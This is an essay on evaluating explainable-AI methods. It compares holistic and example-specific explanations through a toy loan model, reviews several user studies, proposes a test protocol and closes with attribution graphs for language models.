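| Why a car and not a truck? | Cars become less likely and trucks more likely |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | The sports car becomes less likely and other cars more likely |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | The convertible gains on the sports car |

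The study compared ten methods on four networks and three sets of photographs, adapting the methods to each question where necessary. Iterated Integrated Attributions had the best results throughout, and the ranking of the other methods hardly changed from one question to the next. This suggests that a technique that works well for one question can usually be adapted to the others. It doesn't mean that one map can answer every question, since the maps differed.

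Elisha and colleagues also conclude that broad groups are easier to explain than narrow classes, because the scores for groups were higher. That doesn't follow, since the four scores have different formulas and a 40 on one need not be better than a 20 on another.

The bigger gap is that the study had no human participants. Its scores measure whether a map answers the intended question for the network, but not whether a viewer knows what that question was. Printing "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" above the map might solve much of the problem, and researchers could test this fairly easily. The problem is smaller for the loan model, where the only alternative to "refuse" is "approve".

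### A property of the method or of its display

If a caption can change what a viewer learns from a map, visual form may not be a property of the explanation method. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) takes a similar view of "composition", the Co-12 property that covers an explanation's format. It leaves composition out when scoring methods that explain by prototypes, on the grounds that the property is either guaranteed by design or identical across these methods. Scoring it would then not help anyone choose between them.

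The same explanation can often take several forms. SHAP's figures for B could appear as two bars or as the sentence "debt counted three and a half times as much as income". A's counterfactual could be a sentence or an arrow on a chart. The better form may depend on the data, as people's preferences among methods do.

However, an explanation's content limits how it can be displayed. An arrow on a chart can show a counterfactual that changes two features, but not one that changes five. A list of rules for 48 features won't fit in any single drawing, and a detailed heat map would be very hard to put into words. These limits come from the method and the model, so it makes sense to keep visualisation on the list in a narrower sense, as the requirement that a picture can show the whole explanation. One way to check is to give someone only the picture and ask them to write the explanation down.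 The staircase passes because a reader can recover all three thresholds from it. A plot of two features out of seven passes as an explanation of that slice, but not of the model.

Labels, colours and the task also affect whether people read a picture correctly and benefit from it, so only tests of a particular display can show whether it works. Xuan and colleagues gave each type of explanation its usual format because they thought that forcing all four into one format would make some of them unintelligible. This was sensible for comparing types, but it can't show what the drawing itself contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same content in different forms. One group could see A's counterfactual as an arrow on the staircase and the other as "Income 40: approve", and both would look for the smallest change that gets A the loan.

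## Comparing holistic and example-specific explanations fairly

The loan model's rule list shows an auditor everything the model does, while the counterfactual "Income 40: approve" shows applicant A what to do next. The rule list will have an advantage if researchers test only for an overview, as will the counterfactual if they test only for advice. To avoid this bias, researchers need to know what each kind of explanation is good for before they design the test.

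### The best case for each side

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a strong case for explaining the whole model. They argue that most XAI research applies one method to one situation at a time, and so ends up "missing the forest for the trees". One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map of that photograph could correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't show why CLIP relied on the writing. Researchers who studied the network itself found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made this kind of mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous, and nobody could test it on every possible object and label.

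Kästner and Crook reserve the word "holistic" for explanations that capture a model's entire functional structure, meaning its working parts and how they interact. By that standard, the lender's global importance ranking isn't holistic. Neither is their own main example, a group of curve-detecting neurons that researchers traced through five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does, and a copy that one of the researchers built by hand responded very similarly. This is good evidence that a large mechanism can have a short description, but not that a whole network can.

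The best argument for explaining single cases is that an explanation of the whole model is usually too long or too coarse for the person who needs it. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, fitted a decision tree to the records of 2,669 patients to predict heart disease. The tree had 19 end points, but each patient follows only one path of at most five questions. The other paths are irrelevant to that patient unless a change in weight or smoking would lead to one of them. A shorter explanation can be too coarse, as the importance ranking is for B.

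Kästner and Crook accept that some methods explain particular outputs well enough, and they call counterfactuals crucial to people's agency. So the two sides disagree more about which question is more important than about which explanation is better.

### When a criterion may favour one side

Any list of criteria that includes example specificity favours example-specific explanations over holistic ones. The loan model's rule list scores zero on this criterion, however accurate and clear it is, because every applicant receives the same text. The "completeness" entry in Sokol and Flach's fact sheet has the opposite bias, since it rewards explanations that apply to many cases.

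Such a bias is legitimate if the explanation's purpose requires it. A lender writing refusal letters can reasonably insist that each letter address the applicant's own case, and an auditor looking for unlawful rules can reasonably insist on an account of the whole model. The bias isn't legitimate when someone uses the same criteria to claim that one method explains models better in general.

If the purpose requires example specificity, specificity works better as a minimum requirement than as part of a total score, because a reader who sees only the total can't tell that a penalty comes from the choice of criterion.

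Researchers can also test what readers learn about their own case, rather than whether the text differs between cases. A can find the reason for the refusal by comparing an income of 38 and a debt of 10 with the rule list's three thresholds. With 300 thresholds, this would be tedious and error-prone. This version of the criterion is fair to holistic explanations because they score lower only if readers fail to apply them.

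### What two user studies compared

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) developed a method that produces global and local explanations in the same units. It measures how much concepts such as "striped" contribute to the output of a neural network that labels images. For each concept, a simple classifier learns to distinguish the network's internal activity on images that show the concept from its activity on other images. This gives a direction that represents the concept. An image's local score is the part of the change in predicted probability between a baseline, such as a blank image, and that image that comes from moving in the concept's direction. The global explanation is the average of these scores over many images.

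In the user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Everyone received basic information, such as training examples and the network's accuracy. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with a separate column for the ten images whose true label people couldn't agree on.

| Information | People | All images | Network right (19) | Network wrong (11) | Label unclear (10) |
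|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Basic and global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Basic, global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The published figures are not quite consistent, since 0.69 is higher than all three figures it should average. Even so, the people who had both kinds of explanation clearly did best, and they agreed with each other much more about what the network would do.

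The apparent advantage of local explanations may come partly from combining them with global scores. Some participants said they used the global scores to decide how much weight to give the local explanations. None of the three groups had local explanations alone, so the study can't show how much the combination mattered.

A more serious problem is that the local scores accompanied the test images, so they may have given the answers away. Schrouff and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case, the last layer of a two-class model with a neutral baseline:

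$$ICS = \left(\frac{v^{T}w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5).$$

Here $v$ is the concept's direction, $w$ contains the last layer's weights, and $p$ is the model's predicted probability. The squared term can't be negative, so the score is never negative when the model predicts "yes" and never positive when it predicts "no". A reader could predict the output from the score's sign without knowing the concept.

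The zebra network had 1,000 classes, so this formula doesn't apply to it exactly. But for one of the study's images, a cross between a donkey and a zebra, the network didn't label the image "zebra" and every concept scored zero. Participants wondered whether zero scores meant that the network hadn't given that label. Part of the improvement may therefore come from participants reading the answer off the chart. Hase and Bansal prevented this in their forward test by never explaining the test inputs.

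The global explanations didn't get a fair test either. The drop from 0.69 to 0.65 had a p-value of 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that these explanations do harm. Schrouff and colleagues describe their study as "inherently local" and note that many of the images were borderline cases. A general account of what makes the network classify an image as a zebra is least useful for such images.

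Sivaprasad and colleagues compared local and global explanations of decision trees that predict heart disease. The local explanation was the patient's path through the tree, written as a sentence. The global explanation listed all the rules that lead to a high-risk prediction and identified the one the patient met. Because the global explanation included this detail about the individual patient, this study also lacked a clean comparison.

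The 49 participants whose answers counted saw an easy and a hard version of each kind. They rated the explanations and selected the features they thought the model had used. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understandable | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rated too wordy | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
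| Errors in selecting features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants found the global explanations much wordier, but overall their ratings for understandability and completeness didn't differ significantly between the two types. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most participants preferred global explanations, because a clustering algorithm put 38 of the 49 into two groups that rated them higher. The larger of these groups had only a weak preference.

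The errors are hard to compare because the study used different answer keys for local and global explanations, and because each of the four versions explained a different tree. The correct features were those on the patient's path through the tree for a local explanation, but all the features in the tree for a global one. A participant who read the global explanation and selected only the features in the patient's own rule would have understood the case correctly but still lost marks.

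Participants rated understandability by saying whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. The study did not test whether they could predict another patient's result, so the ratings show only that people felt equally able to do so.

### The scope of the question

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the scope of an explanation from the scope of the question people use it to answer. This gives four combinations, and a test must present different material for each.

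| | Question about one case | Question about the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| **Example-specific explanation** | The explanation of that case | Explanations of many cases from the model |
| **Holistic explanation** | Usually the same explanation for every case | One explanation for each of several models |

"Would B get the loan with 5 less debt?" is a question about one case, while "Does the model ever refuse people for owing too much?" is about the whole model. For the lender's model, the answer to the second question is always yes, so participants asked it about a hundred applicants could just repeat their first correct answer. A researcher instead needs to ask it about several models, some of which ignore debt.

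Chen and colleagues tested people on both kinds of question. For the question about one case, participants saw the size and predicted price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. For the question about the whole model, they had to say whether the training data had a fault in which some people's missing ages had been replaced with the average age. Each figure in the table comes from 20 crowd workers, who could have scored 50% by guessing.

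| Explanation | Effect of a longer item | Fault in the data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 64.4% |
| None | 48.6% | 40.7% |

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it supplies its own explanations. Only LIME helped with the furniture question, while only SHAP and GAM helped people find the fault. Averaging over the two questions would make the three methods look almost equal and hide the most useful result.

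All the explanations in these tests were example-specific, so the experiments provide no results for the holistic row of the table. But they show how explanations of single cases can answer a question about the whole model. Before testing people, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to answer the same questions from the same information. A network given SHAP values for one person detected the fault 63.2% of the time. This rose to 84% with values for 10 people and 99.8% with values for 100. The researchers therefore showed the crowd workers scatter plots combining the explanations for 1,000 people.

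The tests with neural networks also show how much accuracy can rise when an explanation reveals the answer. In a test on income data, the networks had to predict a model's output for a person, with or without a LIME explanation for that person. After 16 training examples, they were right 82.3% of the time without explanations and 94.2% with them. LIME's display included its own estimate of the model's output. When Chen and colleagues removed this and other extra figures, leaving only the feature weights, accuracy was 86.3%, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the extra figures.

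### Getting from one scope to the other

Some explanations can cover both the whole model and a single case. A decision tree is the simplest example, because one path through it explains a single case and always agrees with the full tree. A path shows why a patient got a particular result, but the quickest way to a better one may be on another branch. The wording of a path can also mislead. Sivaprasad and colleagues used "even if" for facts that pointed the other way, as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker". In the hard versions, about half or more of the participants left out such features when they selected what the model had used.

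When the model isn't a tree, researchers can combine many explanations of single cases, but a plain average may lose important information. In the loan model, the average SHAP value over all applicants is exactly 0 for both income and debt, because the positive and negative values cancel. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.33 for income and 0.19 for debt, which is another global ranking that is wrong for B.

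People also generalise informally from a few explanations, and *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how wrong these generalisations can be. In one film review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a value of 0.48 towards a positive classification. A reader might conclude that the model gives high values to all very positive words. Zhou and colleagues turned this into an exact rule that any word at least as positive as "memorable" has a value of 0.48 or more. The rule applied to 1.6% of words and was true for only 3.1% of those. To make it true 90% of the time, they had to lower the limit from 0.48 to −0.01, which leaves little more than the claim that positive words rarely count against a film.

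They judge such rules by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose values fall within the range that the rule gives.
- Sharpness is high if the range is narrow, and equals 1 minus the probability that a randomly chosen word's value falls within it.

The measures also apply to the loan model. From A's explanation, someone might infer that income has a SHAP value of −0.48 for everyone who earns less than 40. This rule covers 40% of applicants but is valid for only 40% of them, because the value is −0.28 for those who owe more than 20. Changing the rule to "between −0.48 and −0.28" makes it valid for everyone it covers, but less sharp.

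Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that covered every word in the reviews. On new sentences the rules were 89.4% valid, but their sharpness was only 26.2%, so a random value would have fallen within the stated range about 74% of the time. This low sharpness supports the complaint that holistic accounts are coarse. Writing a separate rule for each word in 30 reviews produced more than 500 rules but covered less than 60% of the words in new reviews.

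A map of regions is a compromise between one explanation for everyone and a separate one for each person. In *Equi-explanation Maps*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) start with a box that contains all the inputs of interest. At each corner, their algorithm finds the nearest point on the decision boundary and fits a linear model there. If the explanations at the corners differ too much, it splits the box in two and repeats. It then merges boxes with similar explanations and gives each resulting region an average explanation.

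SHAP values divide the loan model into regions in a similar way. They are constant within each of six rectangles, which the table gives as (income, debt) pairs.

| | Income below 40 | Income 40 to below 80 | Income 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at most 20 | −0.48, +0.12 | +0.22, +0.42 | +0.52, +0.12 |
| Debt above 20 | −0.28, −0.08 | −0.08, −0.28 | +0.72, −0.08 |

A is in the top left rectangle and B is in the bottom middle one. The map clearly shows that debt matters more than income only for people who earn between 40 and 80, which neither the global ranking nor any single explanation shows. But the map is much longer than the rule list. In Chowdhury's format, each rectangle needs four numbers for its limits and two for its explanation, so the map takes 36 numbers, while the rule list has three thresholds.

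Chowdhury and colleagues found the same trade-off on two medical data sets. Their maps agreed with the models on 86% and 88% of sampled points, while the best competing method agreed on 62% in both data sets. By the team's own measure, the maps were also about five times as long.

Chowdhury and colleagues then asked ten students to use a map and a list of if-then rules. The students were 8.5% more accurate with the rule list when they predicted the model's output, and 46% more accurate with the map when they named the main features in a region. The researchers conclude that maps are "unarguably" better for naming the main features. That claim is too strong for a study of ten people, especially since the correct answers came from LIME, which produces feature weights much like those in the map.

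### Four new applicants

The loan model can show how much the choice of question affects a comparison. Suppose three people each see one explanation and then predict the decisions for four new applicants. The first sees the rule list. The second sees A's counterfactual and assumes that anyone who earns at least 40 gets a loan. The third sees B's counterfactual and assumes that anyone who owes at most 20 gets one.

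| Income, debt | Model's decision | Rule list | From A's counterfactual | From B's counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve (wrong) |
| 50, 10 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 50, 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve (wrong) | Refuse |
| 85, 40 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse (wrong) |
| **Correct** | | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The rule list scores highest, as expected, because it contains the whole model. B's counterfactual gets two applicants right, the same as predicting "refuse" every time, but four applicants are too few to judge it by. Over the whole assumed population, predictions would be correct for 72% of applicants with B's counterfactual, 76% with A's and 64% with "refuse" every time.

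If A asks "What would change my result?", the order is different. The counterfactual shows directly that an income of 40 would be enough. With the rule list, A has to work out that one rule requires 42 more income and another only 2 more, then choose the easier one.

How much a person has to read also depends on how many cases they deal with. Suppose each refused applicant gets a letter that names the nearest approved point. Out of 100 typical applicants, the model refuses 64. Forty of the letters need one condition, and the other 24, to applicants who earn less than 40 and owe more than 20, need two. That makes 88 conditions, or about 1.4 per letter, while the rule list always has three. Each applicant therefore has less to read in a letter, but an auditor who reads all the letters has 88 conditions to read instead of three. On average, the rule list is shorter for anyone who needs to understand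 three or more refusals.

A fairer comparison would give both sides the same amount of reading. Three conditions are enough to state either the rule list or three counterfactuals, one for A and two for B ("debt 20" and "income 80"). A careful reader who also knows A's and B's details could work out the full rule list from these counterfactuals and predict every decision correctly. A less careful reader might think that meeting any one of the conditions is enough, and would be right for only 60% of applicants, which is worse than predicting that everyone is refused. Because results depend so much on the reader, calculations about ideal readers can't replace a test with real ones.

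### A protocol for comparing them

The following protocol is a new proposal that combines the strengths of these studies and tries to fill their gaps. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Explain the same model.** Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the models. Chen and colleagues wanted to do this but couldn't, because their software for SHAP didn't support the GAM.
2. **Ask both kinds of question.** Participants could look for the smallest change that reverses one person's refusal, and also say whether a model contains a certain rule. The second question needs several models, only some of which contain it.
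3. **Set an equal reading budget.** The limit could be a number of words or minutes, and should include the details of any cases shown. Researchers should try at least two limits, since a tight one may cut a holistic explanation short and a generous one leaves room for many single cases. They should also decide in advance how to pick those cases.
4. **Test on held-out items.** When participants predict a decision, they must not see an explanation of that decision. When they look for the smallest change, a counterfactual may supply the answer, because that is its job. A follow-up should then ask about a slightly different person, such as A with a debt of 25.
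5. **Include an unexplained baseline.** One group should see only cases and decisions. With groups for example-specific explanations, holistic explanations and both together, this makes four groups, including the one missing from Schrouff's study.
6. **Report the results by question.** A total would depend on how much weight each question gets.

The main drawback is that this design needs many participants, because four groups, two kinds of question and two reading limits give sixteen combinations to fill. Researchers could need fewer participants if they gave each person both kinds of question, with different models to prevent answers from carrying over. They could also use trained networks to eliminate unhelpful explanations first, as Chen and colleagues did.

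Under this protocol, an explanation of the whole model may do better than an example-specific one on both kinds of question if it fits within the reading limit, as the loan model's rule list does. It may do worse on both if the model has thousands of rules.

### Explaining one prompt to a language model

Language models are too large for a complete rule list, and much recent work explains them one prompt at a time. In 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. These are diagrams of the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to its output. The general method works as follows:

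1. Researchers train "transcoders" to imitate the parts of the model called multi-layer perceptrons, which process information at each position in the text. A transcoder describes this processing as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can interpret them.
2. For a given prompt, they replace the perceptrons with the transcoders and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong. The result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.
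3. They freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions, and the scaling factors at their values for the prompt. The remaining calculation is linear, so they can work out how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the least important parts and interpret the rest. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that reads images and text, human experts derive the final circuit.

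An attribution graph is example-specific, and its size depends on how much the researchers remove. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the connections that account for 95% of the effect passing through connections. Lower percentages would give a smaller graph that leaves out more of the effect.

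Even a long graph is incomplete. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, for instance, the graph can't show what produced them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining the patterns in terms of features and adding the results to the graph.

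Some of what a graph shows may apply to other prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, notes that the connection between two transcoder features is the same for every input if the path runs only through perceptrons. Paths that involve attention depend on the prompt. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison reports that Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt in three languages and found similar circuits for each. This is promising, but a claim about how the model works in general needs the equivalent of Zhou's coverage and validity. Researchers would have to state which prompts the circuit should apply to, then check how often the model uses it on those prompts.

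This approach suits the question of whether models plan rhymes, which is about the whole model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes work in which Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans a rhyming word. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect what it writes. A researcher could test both conditions on many prompts before claiming that the model plans its rhymes.

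The protocol could then compare a graph of one poem with a short general description of how the model rhymes. One group would study the graph, another the description, a third both, and a fourth only poems that the model had written. Every group would predict how the model ends new lines and which change to a given line would make it choose a different rhyme. The new lines must exclude the one in the graph, because an attribution graph ends with the model's output and would therefore show the answer. Anthropic's released tools work with popular open-weights models, so researchers outside the company could run such a test.

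A graph that takes a participant five minutes to read may have taken an expert much longer to simplify and label. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes grouping related features automatically to reduce this work. Until such tools are reliable, a fair comparison should report both the expert's time and the reader's, just as Zhou and colleagues reported the three hours that went into their nine rules.
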